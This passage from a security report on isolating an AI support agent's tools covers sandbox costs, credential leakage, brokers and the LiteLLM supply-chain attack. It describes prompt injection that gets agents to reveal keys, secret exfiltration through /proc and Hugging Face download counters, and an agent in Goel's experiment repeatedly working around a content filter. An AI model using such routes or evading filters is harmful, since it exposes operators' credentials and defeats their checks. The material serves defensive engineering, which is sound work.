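| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker, booted from scratch | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms | Not reported separately |

A Python tool would take longer in every row than the Rust program tested, because it has to load its libraries. Better snapshots, which are saved copies of a running virtual machine's memory, can reduce that delay. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that chooses a small set of snapshots to suit the code agents run. The system prepared sandboxes 6.3 times as fast as a single large image did.

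Published startup times for Firecracker vary widely. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) gives 94.1 ms for starting an empty function, or 30.1 ms if the virtual machine is already configured. The first figure is less than a tenth of Segarra and colleagues' 1,055 ms, probably because the guests boot different software and the timings cover different steps. Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime, took 5.6 ms for the empty function but about 150 to 160 ms for image processing and other heavier code.

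Wang and Zheng found that a trivial command took about 6 ms under Sandlock and 44 times as long, roughly a quarter of a second, in a plain Docker container. They used a different machine from Segarra and colleagues, so their result doesn't show that gVisor starts faster than a plain container. *Kirin* (2026) compares Docker with WebAssembly directly and finds that Docker's slowest starts take five times as long as WebAssembly's.

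These delays matter most when the company starts new sandboxes often. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents running under gVisor in healthcare, a model call took 500 to 3,000 ms, while gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. One gVisor start of 161 ms is tolerable next to a model call of that length. If an agent makes 100 tool calls in a turn, starting a new sandbox for each adds about 16 seconds with gVisor or 7 seconds with a Firecracker snapshot, compared with a third of a second for starting plain processes. Keeping one gVisor sandbox open for all 100 calls adds about 0.2 seconds in total, including its start.

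There are fewer good measurements of memory use. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) reports that a small control program for mobile networks used 9.70 MB when it ran directly on the machine, 2.93 times as much in a container and 3.28 times as much in WebAssembly. If each container adds about 19 MB, as it did there, giving each of the support agent's 12 tools its own container would add roughly 225 MB, and doing so separately for each of the 40 sessions would add about 9 GB. Python tools with large libraries would use more, because each container loads its own copy of them.

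MicroVMs use more memory when they boot from scratch, since each one loads a full kernel. Segarra and colleagues' minimal virtual machine used about a tenth of the memory of a freshly booted Linux microVM, but only 30 to 50% less than one restored from a snapshot. Snapshots therefore seem to save most of the memory and start-up time.

### One kind of flaw in two places: n8n

n8n is a useful test of how much placement matters, because its advisories describe the consequences of the same flaws under two placements. Its Code node runs JavaScript or Python that users write, inside a language-level sandbox. On n8n 1.x with the task-runner feature switched off, that code runs in the main n8n process with no isolation at all. With task runners on, the operator chooses between two modes:

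- **Internal mode:** n8n starts the runner as a child process with the same user and group IDs as n8n itself. n8n's *Set up task runners* calls this "insecure by design".
- **External mode:** the runner works in a sidecar, a separate container next to n8n's.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6392* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 advisory about an escape from the Python sandbox, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. The advisory recommends a lower rating for external mode, where the escape is "limited to the sidecar container". It contrasts this with running code "within the main n8n process", although the runner in internal mode is actually a child process with its own memory. That separation gives little protection in practice, because n8n warns that code escaping an internal runner has the same access as n8n, including to stored credentials.

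Two more advisories followed later that month. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* covers the Python sandbox, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) covers the JavaScript sandbox. Exploiting either flaw required an account with permission to create or edit workflows. With internal runners, the attacker could take over the whole n8n host, whereas with external runners they might be able to read or interfere with other tasks on the same runner. n8n fixed both flaws in versions 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1.

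Upgrading n8n repairs the sandbox but doesn't move the runner. n8n has deprecated internal mode and plans to remove it, but its documentation still lists it as the default. Changing the setting to external may not be enough. In a forum post, *Internal "JS Task Runner" spawns despite N8N_RUNNERS_MODE=external in v2.0.3*, one user reported that an internal runner started anyway and took the tasks. The report is unconfirmed, but it takes only a minute to list the running processes and see which one is running the tasks.

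The weakness that remains in external mode would affect the support agent too. If the company runs `read_attachment` in a single long-lived container, a malicious PDF from one customer could take over the parser and read the files that other customers send afterwards. n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends an unprivileged user, a read-only file system and a rule that blocks access to process environments. These measures are worth copying, but they don't isolate one task from the next. Starting a new container for each file does, though it adds a start-up delay.

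### The model context that tools still share

A malicious or faulty tool can influence every later call even if each tool has its own container, because all the tools' results go into one prompt. Pirch and colleagues contrast this with an operating system, where programs in a chain pass data through explicit channels such as pipes and can't read each other's memory.

Pirch and colleagues' attacks on the sandboxed agent NemoClaw show what a strong outer boundary can and cannot protect. Four of the five sandboxing attacks failed, including those that tried to overwrite the agent's code and to steal credentials, but all five attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory succeeded. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so the results show which attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

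The earlier *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), formerly called SecGPT, tried to separate the context as well as the code. It gave each third-party app its own language model and memory in a module called a spoke. A trusted hub passed the user's request to the right spoke. Spokes could contact each other only by sending requests in a fixed format through the hub, with the user's permission.

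In one of the paper's examples, a user has two ride-sharing apps installed in the same assistant. If the apps share a context, the first can include an instruction to inflate the second's fares whenever the user compares them. In IsolateGPT, that instruction reaches only the first app's model. Wu and colleagues tested such cases, along with attacks from an existing benchmark, and report that the design protected against them. IsolateGPT also completed the same tasks as a version without isolation, with an overhead below 30% for 75.73% of the test queries.

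*ACE* (2025) then identified three new attacks on IsolateGPT, which disrupt the flow of execution, hijack the hub's execution manager or manipulate its planner. When a spoke finishes, the execution manager prompts its own model with the spoke's output, the user's request and the earlier context, and the model decides what to do next. So although IsolateGPT stopped apps from writing directly into each other's context, an app could still supply text to the model that chooses the next step.

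Wang and Zheng cite other designs that separate the component exposed to untrusted content from the one with sensitive permissions. Sandlock can enforce this separation by running the two as stages joined by a pipe, each with its own file and network rules. Wang and Zheng add that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but not what it writes into the pipe, so a compromised first stage can still affect the second.

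The support company can apply the same idea without a separate model for each tool. `read_attachment` could return a few typed fields, such as an order number, a date and an amount, and the harness could reject anything else. This leaves very little room for an injected instruction. It works for receipts but not for a customer's letter of complaint, where the agent needs the text itself. The company has to assume that the model may follow instructions in a letter, so it has to enforce limits in tools such as `issue_refund`.

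### The case for leaving a tool in the process

Isolation adds work, and some tools may not benefit from it. The tools best suited to running in the agent's process are short, reviewed functions that are called often, handle no secrets and take no untrusted input. `check_return_window`, which only compares two dates, nearly fits this description.

An attacker has almost no way into such a function. Running it in a separate container would add an image to patch, a message format to maintain and another service that can fail during a customer's conversation. It would also lengthen each call from less than a microsecond to at least a hundred microseconds. Ignoring the principle of least privilege seems to do little harm here.

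Speed is a good reason to keep a worker process running between calls, which avoids the start-up delay. It justifies running a tool in the agent's own process only if the tool handles large Python objects that are slow to copy. In Segarra and colleagues' test, an ordinary process responded in 0.12 ms. At that rate, a thousand calls would add about 0.12 seconds, which a customer wouldn't notice next to the model's own delay.

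"No untrusted input" is also hard to guarantee. The model supplies the dates, and it may have just read a hostile PDF. The danger is small for two dates because the function can reject anything that isn't a date. It would be larger for a function that runs a complicated search pattern on free text, since some inputs can keep such a pattern running for minutes.

The more serious objection is that the review covers only one version of the code. A developer may later add a public-holiday package to count working days correctly. Third-party code then runs alongside every credential in the process, and probably nobody reconsiders where the tool should run. An automated test can catch this by failing whenever the module imports anything outside the standard library. With that test in place, it seems reasonable to leave `check_return_window` where it is.

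### A decision rule for four of the support agent's tools

The company can place each tool by working through these rules in order:

1. If the tool parses files or runs code that outsiders can supply, and also needs a credential, split it into two tools.
2. If it parses such files or runs such code, give it no credentials and no network, and run it in gVisor or a microVM that starts afresh for each file.
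3. If it holds a credential, run it in a container under its own user account, with only the credentials it needs. Tools that need exactly the same credentials can share a container.
4. If it does neither, it can stay in the agent's process as long as it uses only reviewed code and the standard library, takes simple arguments and always finishes quickly. Otherwise it should run in a child process with file and system-call limits.

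**`read_attachment`** falls under the second rule. gVisor is easier if the company already uses containers, and it also works on cloud machines that don't offer hardware virtualization. Where virtualization is available, a Firecracker snapshot starts faster. Either adds little delay overall because most messages have no attachment.

The company should move the parser out of the shared process first. With the earlier invented figures of a 10% yearly chance of compromise for the parser and 2% for each other tool, the shared process exposes 2.79 credentials a year on average. Moving only the parser reduces this to 1.99.

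**`save_attachment`** also receives files from strangers, but it copies them to storage without interpreting them, so the third rule applies. Its container holds the cloud role and is the only one of the 12 that needs to reach the metadata service. If a developer later adds thumbnails, the first rule will apply because producing them requires parsing images. The thumbnail code should go in a sandbox like the parser's, and `save_attachment` should receive only the result.

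`issue_refund` belongs in a separate long-lived container that holds the payment key and the orders-database password. The other tools then can't reach the payment key, but a misled model can still call `issue_refund`, so the tool needs its own checks on the order and the amount. The harness should pass the customer's identity from the logged-in session, because an injected instruction could change it if the model supplied it as an argument.

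**`check_return_window`** can stay in the agent's process under the fourth rule. The risk this adds depends on which credentials the agent still holds. If the tool has a 2% chance of being compromised each year, which is probably too high for a reviewed date function, it adds 0.2 expected credential exposures a year when the agent holds all 10 credentials, or 0.02 when it holds only the key it uses to call the model.

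## Keeping credentials out of a tool's reach

Isolating a tool protects a credential only if the credential stays outside the tool's environment. If the support company moves `translate_message` into its own container but copies the agent's `.env` file into the image, the tool can still read every key in that file. So the company also has to decide how to give each tool the secrets it needs, and that decision depends on how secrets leak.

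### How credentials leave a shared process

Environment variables and credential files are the easiest routes to credentials for a tool running in the agent's process. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that MCP servers receive the same kinds of secrets mostly as command-line arguments or environment variables, often from a configuration file. The security firm saw this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. Arguments are the worse choice on a shared Linux machine because, by default, any user can list them with `ps`.

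Deleting an environment variable after startup gives only limited protection. In Python, `del os.environ["PAYMENT_KEY"]` hides the value from later lookups and from new child processes, but the original copy usually remains readable through `/proc`. The payment client also keeps the key in memory because it has to send it with every request.

Code can also leak secrets by accident. Some providers expect the key in the URL, so a failed web request may raise an error that contains it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gives the example of a build tool that fails and writes API keys to its error log. A logging package may then copy the error to an outside monitoring service, where more people can read it.

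Most harnesses return a tool's error to the model so that it can try something else. If the error contains a key, the key is then in the prompt, and the harness sends it to the model provider again with every later call in that session. The key also ends up in the saved transcript, and a customer might get the model to repeat it. In an agent with a shell, a key can reach the prompt without any error, since printing the environment variables is an ordinary step in debugging a program that won't start.

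### The LangChain serialization flaw

Loading saved data can expose a secret too. Programs serialize objects into text or bytes and later deserialize them to get the objects back. LangChain does this when it streams events, stores a conversation or fills a cache. It marks the objects it writes with the key `lc` so its loading function can recognize them. One kind of marked object is a placeholder for a secret. It contains the name of an environment variable, and the loading function can replace the placeholder with the variable's value. This lets a developer save a configured model client without writing its API key to disk.

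GCVE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) reproduces LangChain's advisory on CVE-2025-68664. The saving functions did not escape ordinary data that contained an `lc` key. If an attacker got data formatted like a placeholder for a secret into a conversation, LangChain saved it unchanged, and the loading function then filled in the secret.

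To steal a secret this way, an attacker needed all of these conditions:

- The application used `langchain-core`, the framework's central package, in a version before 0.3.81 or from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 1.2.5.
- Data that the attacker could influence reached the loading function with its structure intact. The advisory lists 12 exposed uses of the framework, including an older form of event streaming, message history and some caches.
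- The loading function had permission to read environment variables, which was the default.
- The attacker had some way to receive the result.

An attacker could use prompt injection to influence the metadata fields in a model's response, without supplying a malicious tool or a saved file. According to the advisory, this is the most common route. Cyata (2025), the security company that reported the flaw, also found a way to extract the secret without seeing any of the agent's replies. LangChain allowed its loading function to instantiate a class that immediately sends a web request, and an attacker could choose the request's address and put an environment variable in a header.

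The flaw has a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10. As of 24 December 2025, a day after publication, GCVE recorded a proof of concept but no attacks on real systems. LangChain's fix escapes the data properly. By default, the loading function now also restricts which classes it creates, blocks a template format that can run code, and no longer reads secrets from the environment. The JavaScript version of LangChain had a closely related flaw. According to GCVE, its loading function no longer reads the environment by default either, and now raises an error when it can't find a secret.

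A company that upgraded that December had to upgrade again the following May. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) reports that older parts of LangChain still loaded data with too broad a list of permitted classes, and that the check on secret placeholders could be bypassed. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fix both flaws. Applications are unlikely to be exposed if they reduce each request to a fixed form, such as a plain string, before passing it to LangChain.

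The loading happens in the agent's own process and reads the agent's environment, so isolating the tools would not have prevented any of this. Upgrading fixes these flaws, but keeping credentials out of the agent's environment also protects them from future flaws of this kind.

### Goel's experiment

Goel tested how readily an agent exposes secrets when nothing stops it. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had tools for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and running build pipelines. He ran each of four scenarios ten times without a defence and ten times with one, for 80 runs. A run counted as a leak if a secret appeared in the output, the logs or a network request.

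| Scenario | Defence | Runs with a leak, before and after | Runs that completed the task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell available when only file access is needed | Shorter list of permitted tools | 0% → 0% | 70% → 60% |
| Malicious instructions in repository files | Filter on the files' content | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% |
| Secrets in environment variables | Cleaned environment | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
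| Pipeline script that sends secrets out | Policy check on the script | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

The third scenario is the closest to a shared process. Its result after cleaning is almost guaranteed, because an agent can't leak a variable that isn't there. The more useful findings are that every run leaked the secrets when they were present, and that every run completed its task without them.

The content filter did much worse than cleaning the environment. It added 3,218.6 seconds to the measured time, while cleaning the environment added 22.7. Goel attributes the delay to the agent's repeated attempts to get around the filtered content. The test used only ten runs per condition, one model and invented tasks, so the exact percentages don't apply to other agents, but the gap between the two defences is large enough that it is less likely to be due to chance.

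### Detecting tools that steal credentials

In *MalTool*, Hu and colleagues tested whether scanning a tool before installing it makes such precautions unnecessary. They ran six scanners on 1,300 standalone malicious tools they had generated, 100 for each behaviour; on 5,727 real tools in which they had hidden such code; and on 1,147 repositories of benign tools.

The table shows how the scanners performed on tools that search for credentials in `.env` files. The false-alarm column is the average of the paper's rates for each category of benign tool, weighted by the number of repositories.

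| Scanner | Missed, standalone tools | Missed, hidden in real tools | False alarms on benign repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 11% | 5% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 61% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 51% | 67% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 97% | 90% | Under 1% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 84% | 71% | 36% |
| All six, flagging a tool if any one does | 8% | 4% | 66% |

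The scanners that caught most of the credential-stealing tools also flagged most of the benign ones. Two of the researchers read the code of 200 benign tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious. The combined scanner's overall accuracy was 81.4%, but flagging every tool would have scored about 86%, because about 86% of the test samples were malicious.

Malicious tools are hard to detect partly because many legitimate tools also read a key from a `.env` file and send it to a web service. A scanner has to judge whether the service is the right one. These particular tools were easy to make harmless, however, because they looked for a file that the company could keep out of their reach.

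### How MCP servers receive their keys

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), from the security company Astrix, reports that 53% of MCP servers rely on static credentials and that 79% of API keys come from environment variables. Articles about MCP security often repeat both figures. Skverer's team found 5,205 repositories on GitHub, downloaded the README file of each, and had a language model classify the server's credentials from it.

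The figures therefore describe the developers' setup instructions, not running systems. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages probably describe about 3,600 servers rather than the 5,200 in the article's title. The team also searched for the most-starred repositories first, and popular servers may differ from obscure ones.

The 53% covers API keys and personal access tokens, which usually stay valid for a long time. Another 8.5% of servers used OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue limited tokens to a program acting for a user. The model couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4%. About 86% of the servers it could classify used static credentials, so 53% may be an underestimate.

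The 79% applies only to API keys, although one of the article's headings presents it as a share of all servers. Skverer reports that the model struggled to tell environment variables from configuration files, because setup instructions often put a key in a file that the host then loads into the environment. The figure is best read as a rough share of servers that have no more advanced way to receive a key than these two. Astrix sells products for managing such credentials, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but it describes its method openly enough for others to repeat it.

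### METR's stolen model key

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). A researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that was reachable from the internet through a Google login. The server held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. A language model had written most of the application's code, and a flaw in that code silently disabled the login.

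The attacker found the server and got an agent to reveal its key by prompting it. They also installed an SSH key, which let them log in to the machine whenever they wanted. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model developer had given METR for free.

METR lists several reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its staff were used to heavy usage and spurious errors, not all users could see on its dashboard the requests the provider had refused for exceeding a limit, and a key like this one could not be given a spending limit at the time.

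METR doesn't say whether the agent's tools ran in the agent's process, so the incident is not evidence about shared-process execution in particular. The attacker got in because of the failed login. The theft also required that the agent, or a tool it could call, could read the key, which a child process with an inherited environment could have done. Once the attacker could log in to the machine, separating the tools on it would probably not have protected the key, but keeping the key on a different machine would have.

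### Removing credentials and passing each tool its own

The easiest remedy is to delete every credential that no tool needs. Old test keys, second copies of the `.env` file and tokens for services the company no longer uses all add to what a thief can take. METR applied the same remedy to its whole organization after its incident, when it expanded its rules on putting its credentials on machines it doesn't own.

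The support company's inventory shows that each of its 10 credentials is used by at least one tool, so the company can't delete any of them outright. But if the model translated messages itself, the company would no longer need the translation credential and could cancel its translation account.

The next step is to give each tool only its own credentials, and something other than the agent should supply them. If the agent starts each tool with an environment that contains only that tool's credentials, such as a carrier key for `track_parcel`, the agent still has to hold every tool's credentials, and any hostile code in its process can read them. Container platforms can instead mount a secret as a file in only the container that needs it, so the agent needs no credential except the key it uses to call the model.

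Astrix's free tool, MCP Secret Wrapper, partly keeps credentials out of a tool's reach. It fetches a secret from a credential vault and starts the MCP server with the secret in an environment variable, so the secret is no longer in a configuration file on disk. Any code in the server can still read the variable, so Skverer's claim that this leaves no exposed secrets on the host machine seems too strong. The wrapper also has to log in to the vault. If the server runs under the same account as the wrapper, it can presumably use that login to fetch other secrets, unless the vault restricts the login to a single secret.

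Splitting access this way can also narrow what a credential permits. If the company gives `lookup_customer` its own read-only token instead of the one it shares with `update_address`, and the two tools stop sharing a container, a flaw in the lookup tool can no longer change anyone's address.

### Short-lived tokens with limited scope

A tool that needs a credential can still expose it, but a short-lived, scoped token limits the damage because it expires within minutes and allows only certain operations or access to certain records. Trail of Bits recommends issuing such tokens through OAuth but notes that many services don't support it, so their users have to supply a long-lived key.

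Spread evenly over three weeks, the $600,000 loss in METR's case comes to about $300 every 15 minutes. If the attacker had copied a token that expired after 15 minutes and then lost access, the loss would have been about $300. But this attacker could log in to the machine and could have collected each new token as it arrived. Expiry helps most when someone finds a secret later, in a log or a saved transcript, and helps little against an attacker who still has access.

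Limiting a token to one user can matter more than limiting its lifetime. Goel describes "on-behalf-of" tokens, which give an agent no more access than the person it acts for has. For the support agent, the orders system could issue a token for each session that reads only the current customer's orders. If a prompt injection caused the model to look up another customer's order, the orders system would reject the request. This largely solves the confused-deputy problem for lookups, since the agent no longer has authority of its own that an attacker could misuse.

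Goel also notes that someone has to run the system that issues the tokens, and that a scope that is too narrow breaks legitimate work. Many OAuth systems also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived secret for obtaining new tokens. If a tool holds the refresh token, the short lifetime of the other tokens adds little protection. Some services can't cancel a token before it expires. A token's lifetime also has to cover the longest call, or a slow request will fail halfway through.

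### Credential brokers

A credential broker goes further by removing the secret from the tool altogether. It is a separate service that holds the credentials and makes calls for tools that never see them. Suppose a customer asks for $30 back on order 1182:

1. The model requests `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount. The harness attaches a statement, signed by the login system, that identifies the customer in this session, and passes the call to the refund tool's container.
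2. The tool asks the broker to refund $30 on order 1182 and includes the signed statement. It sends no payment key, because it doesn't have one.
3. The broker identifies the tool by the connection that the request arrives on, such as a socket that the operator has mounted only in the refund container. The tool therefore needs no password for the broker, which would be one more secret to steal.
4. The broker checks the signature and its policy. This tool may only request refunds, the order has to belong to the customer, and the amount has to be within a limit.
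5. The broker adds the payment key and sends the request to the payment provider, whose address is fixed in the broker's configuration.
6. The broker records the call and returns only the refund's status and reference number.

If the tool could choose the address, it could make the broker send the payment key to an attacker's server. If the broker forwarded any request to the payment provider, the tool might request a new API key from the provider and read that key in the response. A proxy that only adds a key to outgoing requests hides that key, but the tool can still do everything the key permits.

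The broker has to run outside the agent's process, under an account or on a machine that the tools can't access. If it is a Python class inside the agent, the keys are in the same memory as the tools, and a hostile function could read them or replace the method that checks the policy. Such a class might stop a tool from accidentally logging a key, but it doesn't protect against hostile code. Running the broker as a child process under the agent's own account gives little more protection.

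Even a well-placed broker will carry out harmful requests that its policy allows. Suppose an attacker takes over the refund tool, which can issue refunds of up to $50 each. The tool receives a valid signed statement for every customer whose request reaches it. If all 40 sessions are routed to it and each lasts ten minutes, it receives statements for 240 customers an hour. With one eligible order per customer, it could issue up to $12,000 in refunds an hour, all of which would pass the broker's checks. The company would lose all of that money, though the attacker would gain only the refunds sent to accounts they control.

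A limit on the hourly total would catch this, even though a limit on each refund doesn't. Once the total reaches the limit, a person could approve each further refund. Goel rates human approval as the most secure option for sensitive operations but warns that it is slow and that people tire of approving requests. A total limit would also have helped METR, since a broker can count usage and cut it off even if the model provider offers no spending limit.

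A tool with no credentials may also be able to start something that has them. In Goel's pipeline scenario, the secrets leaked through a script that the agent ran, and the effective defence was to check the script before running it. A broker's policy has to cover operations like this, because a request to start a job is in effect a request to use the job's credentials.

Collecting all the credentials in one place also creates a new target. In the earlier invented example, separated tools that hold their own credentials lose at most about 0.3 credentials a year on average. A broker that holds all 10 would lose the same number if its chance of compromise were 3% a year. Its chance should be lower than that, because it parses no attachments, runs no tools and needs very few libraries. The chance might be 3% or higher for a large general-purpose gateway with dozens of dependencies.

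### Filtering output or removing the secret

A company that finds all this too much work might instead filter secrets out of tool results, logs and replies. It knows its own keys, so the filter can search for their exact values and blank them out. This is easy to add and catches accidental leaks, such as a database password in an error message. Goel says output filtering treats the symptoms of leakage, not the cause, and misses leaks through changed files or the output of other jobs. Hostile code can also encode a key or split it between two messages so that the filter finds no match.

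*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports on a talk at the Black Hat security conference by Elad Meged of the security company Novee. Meged attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and release code. He used the vendors' own repositories and their default settings. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that the attack on Claude Code began with a prompt injection in a GitHub issue.

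After Anthropic fixed the first flaw that Meged found, he found two more. The company had removed the agent's access to the shell, but he still got secrets out through commands for reading data, which the agent could run without approval. In the end he used the public download counters on Hugging Face. A filter on the agent's messages would not check these counters, but an agent that can change one can leak a secret a little at a time to an outsider watching it. There are too many such channels to list in advance, but an agent that has no access to secrets cannot leak them through any of these channels.

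The attack on Gemini CLI shows that a tool must have no way to read the secret. Gemini CLI gave its child processes a cleaned environment, but the parent process still held the secrets, and a child could read them through `/proc`. Cleaning the environment stopped every leak in Goel's experiment, but his agent faced no attacker who looked for another copy.

Codex ran in two passes that shared a workspace, and an attacker could use the first pass to leave instructions that the second, which had greater privileges, treated as trusted.

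Witts reports that the vendors have patched all of the flaws. Anthropic issued several patches and has since added new security features. Google rated its flaw 10, the maximum severity, and redesigned the agent's trust model, and OpenAI split its workflow into isolated jobs. These are press accounts of one company's research, but the vendors' fixes support the main claims. Google and OpenAI both changed what one part of the system could pass to another, which suggests they didn't expect better filtering to be enough.

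Output filters are still useful for logs and error messages, where keys usually leak by accident and nobody is trying to disguise them.

### The support agent's 120 pairs after each remedy

The table shows the effect of applying the remedies in sequence to the shared process's 120 pairs of tool and credential. It assumes that the company has placed the tools as planned, with `check_return_window` still in the agent's process, and that only the orders database and the customer-record system, among the providers, can issue short-lived tokens. The cloud role's credentials expire automatically, so they never count as long-lived.

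| Stage | Pairs in which the tool can read the secret | Of these, long-lived secrets | Pairs in which the tool can use the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared process | 120 | 108 | 120 |
| Unneeded credentials removed | 120 | 108 | 120 |
| Each tool receives only its own | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Short-lived tokens where available | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Broker outside the agent's process | 0 | 0 | 15 |

All 10 credentials are in use, so there are no unneeded ones to remove. If the company could do without one, removing it would eliminate 12 pairs in the shared process.

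Passing each tool only its own credentials makes by far the largest difference. It leaves the 14 pairs that the tools need and one unneeded pair, because `check_return_window` can read the agent's model key. If the other tools can reach the cloud machine's metadata service, up to 10 more tools could obtain the cloud role's credentials.

The last row reaches zero only if the broker uploads attachments and makes the agent's own calls to the model. A compromised tool could then no longer steal a key and use it elsewhere for three weeks, but it could still use the access in those 15 pairs, within the broker's limits, while it was running.

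## Stopping a compromised tool from reaching other systems

Even a tool that can't read any keys can do harm outside its container if the network lets it connect to other systems. Lateral movement usually follows the same steps. An attacker gets code to run in one tool, and the code finds a credential or an open network path. It then calls a second system under the agent's identity, and that system accepts the call as legitimate and carries out the request. The attacker can then repeat the process with any credentials or network access the second system has.

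Suppose a malicious PDF takes over `read_attachment` in the shared process and uses the process's open connection to query the orders database. The database's log shows the usual client, connecting from the usual address with the right password. An administrator reading the log has no reason to suspect the PDF parser, which never needed access to the database.

### Systems that trust the agent

Many internal services have no login and accept any connection from the company's network. Caches, monitoring dashboards and administration pages often work this way. A connection's network address identifies the machine or container it came from, but not the code that opened it, so these services cannot distinguish between the 12 tools when they share a process.

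The cloud metadata service also grants access based on where the caller runs. It requires no password, and the temporary credentials it issues often work from other machines until they expire. In the shared process, `read_attachment` could therefore obtain credentials for the cloud role that only `save_attachment` needs.

A tool that fetches web pages can expose the role's credentials without any hostile code. If a customer gives the tool the metadata service's address, the tool may fetch the credentials and return them as if they were a page. This attack is called server-side request forgery.

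Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster, creates a similar risk. By default, it places a service-account token in each pod (one or more containers that run together). The pod uses the token to identify itself to the API server, the program that controls the cluster. A default account can do very little, but teams often grant an account more permissions for one job and then reuse it for others. If the token lets a compromised tool read the cluster's secrets, the tool gets the credentials of unrelated applications. If the token lets it create pods, the attacker may be able to start one with access to a machine's whole disk.

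An attacker can also affect a second system without connecting to it, because programs often share a database or a message queue. If `track_parcel` could write to the orders database, it could mark an order as returned. A nightly refund job might then pay the customer, using its own valid credentials and unmodified code. This is another example of the confused-deputy problem, except that the attacker supplies a database row instead of a file name.

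A compromised tool can also reach other systems through another agent. Suppose a warehouse agent reads the support agent's tickets and arranges replacement parcels. A compromised tool could put an instruction in a ticket, and the warehouse agent's model might follow it with the warehouse agent's permissions. A firewall wouldn't stop this, because the attacker doesn't need to steal anything or open an unusual connection.

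### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM, a package many agents use to call models, began with Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner. Trend Micro points out that a scanner needs broad read access to the systems it checks, including their environment variables and configuration files, so a compromised scanner can use its legitimate access to collect secrets.

In late February, an attacker stole a token from Trivy's automated build system. Aqua began replacing its credentials on March 1 but did not revoke them all at once. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua said the attacker could have used a still-valid token to collect the new secrets. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy on March 19.

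LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a security check, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the exposure of LiteLLM's publishing token to this dependency. PyPI, the index from which most Python developers install packages, accepted the malicious releases because they were uploaded with valid credentials. The attackers had therefore moved from one organization's systems to another's before anyone installed the package.

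The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 contained the same code and also a `.pth` file, a configuration file that Python reads at startup and that can contain code. This file ran whenever a Python program started in an environment with the package installed, even if the program never used LiteLLM. Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) drew the same distinction on the day of the attack. PyPI's summary says more loosely that the malware "ran on install".

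FutureSearch, a company that builds research agents, was the first to report 1.82.8 to PyPI. An MCP plugin inside the Cursor code editor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency, so nobody at the company had chosen to install that version. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes what the code did in three stages:

1. It collected SSH keys, `.env` files, cloud credentials, Kubernetes configurations, database passwords, shell history and cryptocurrency wallets. It also copied the environment variables and queried the cloud metadata service.
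2. It encrypted the collection and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that resembles LiteLLM's own but does not belong to it.
3. If it found a Kubernetes service-account token, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and to start a privileged pod on every machine. Each pod would mount the machine's disk and install a backdoor.

HiddenLayer also found that the malware tried to spread through Kubernetes. Neither company names a cluster where it succeeded, and success would have depended on the permissions of the token the malware found.

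The malware also crashed at least one machine. The `.pth` file started a child Python process to collect data, but that process read the same `.pth` file on startup and launched another. The number of processes grew exponentially until FutureSearch's machine failed. FutureSearch considers this a bug in the malware. The crash probably helped the defenders, because they would have taken longer to notice the theft without it.

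PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, and HiddenLayer's figures from PyPI's public data show 102,293 for 1.82.8 and 16,846 for 1.82.7. The number of affected machines is unknown, since an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the official LiteLLM Docker image was unaffected because it pins its dependencies to fixed versions.

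LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine, and in its timeline even the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

In August, security companies linked about 2,500 organizations to data from the attack. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) argues that 95% of these organizations were exposed during a five-day collection run, before the malicious packages appeared. If this is right, most of the 2,500 were victims of the wider campaign rather than the LiteLLM package. SOCRadar sells threat intelligence, and its analysis needs independent confirmation.

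According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the attackers also used a compromised GitHub account to close the public report of the attack, deface 15 of the organization's repositories, wipe 182 personal ones and make 70 private ones public.

### What the shared process contributed

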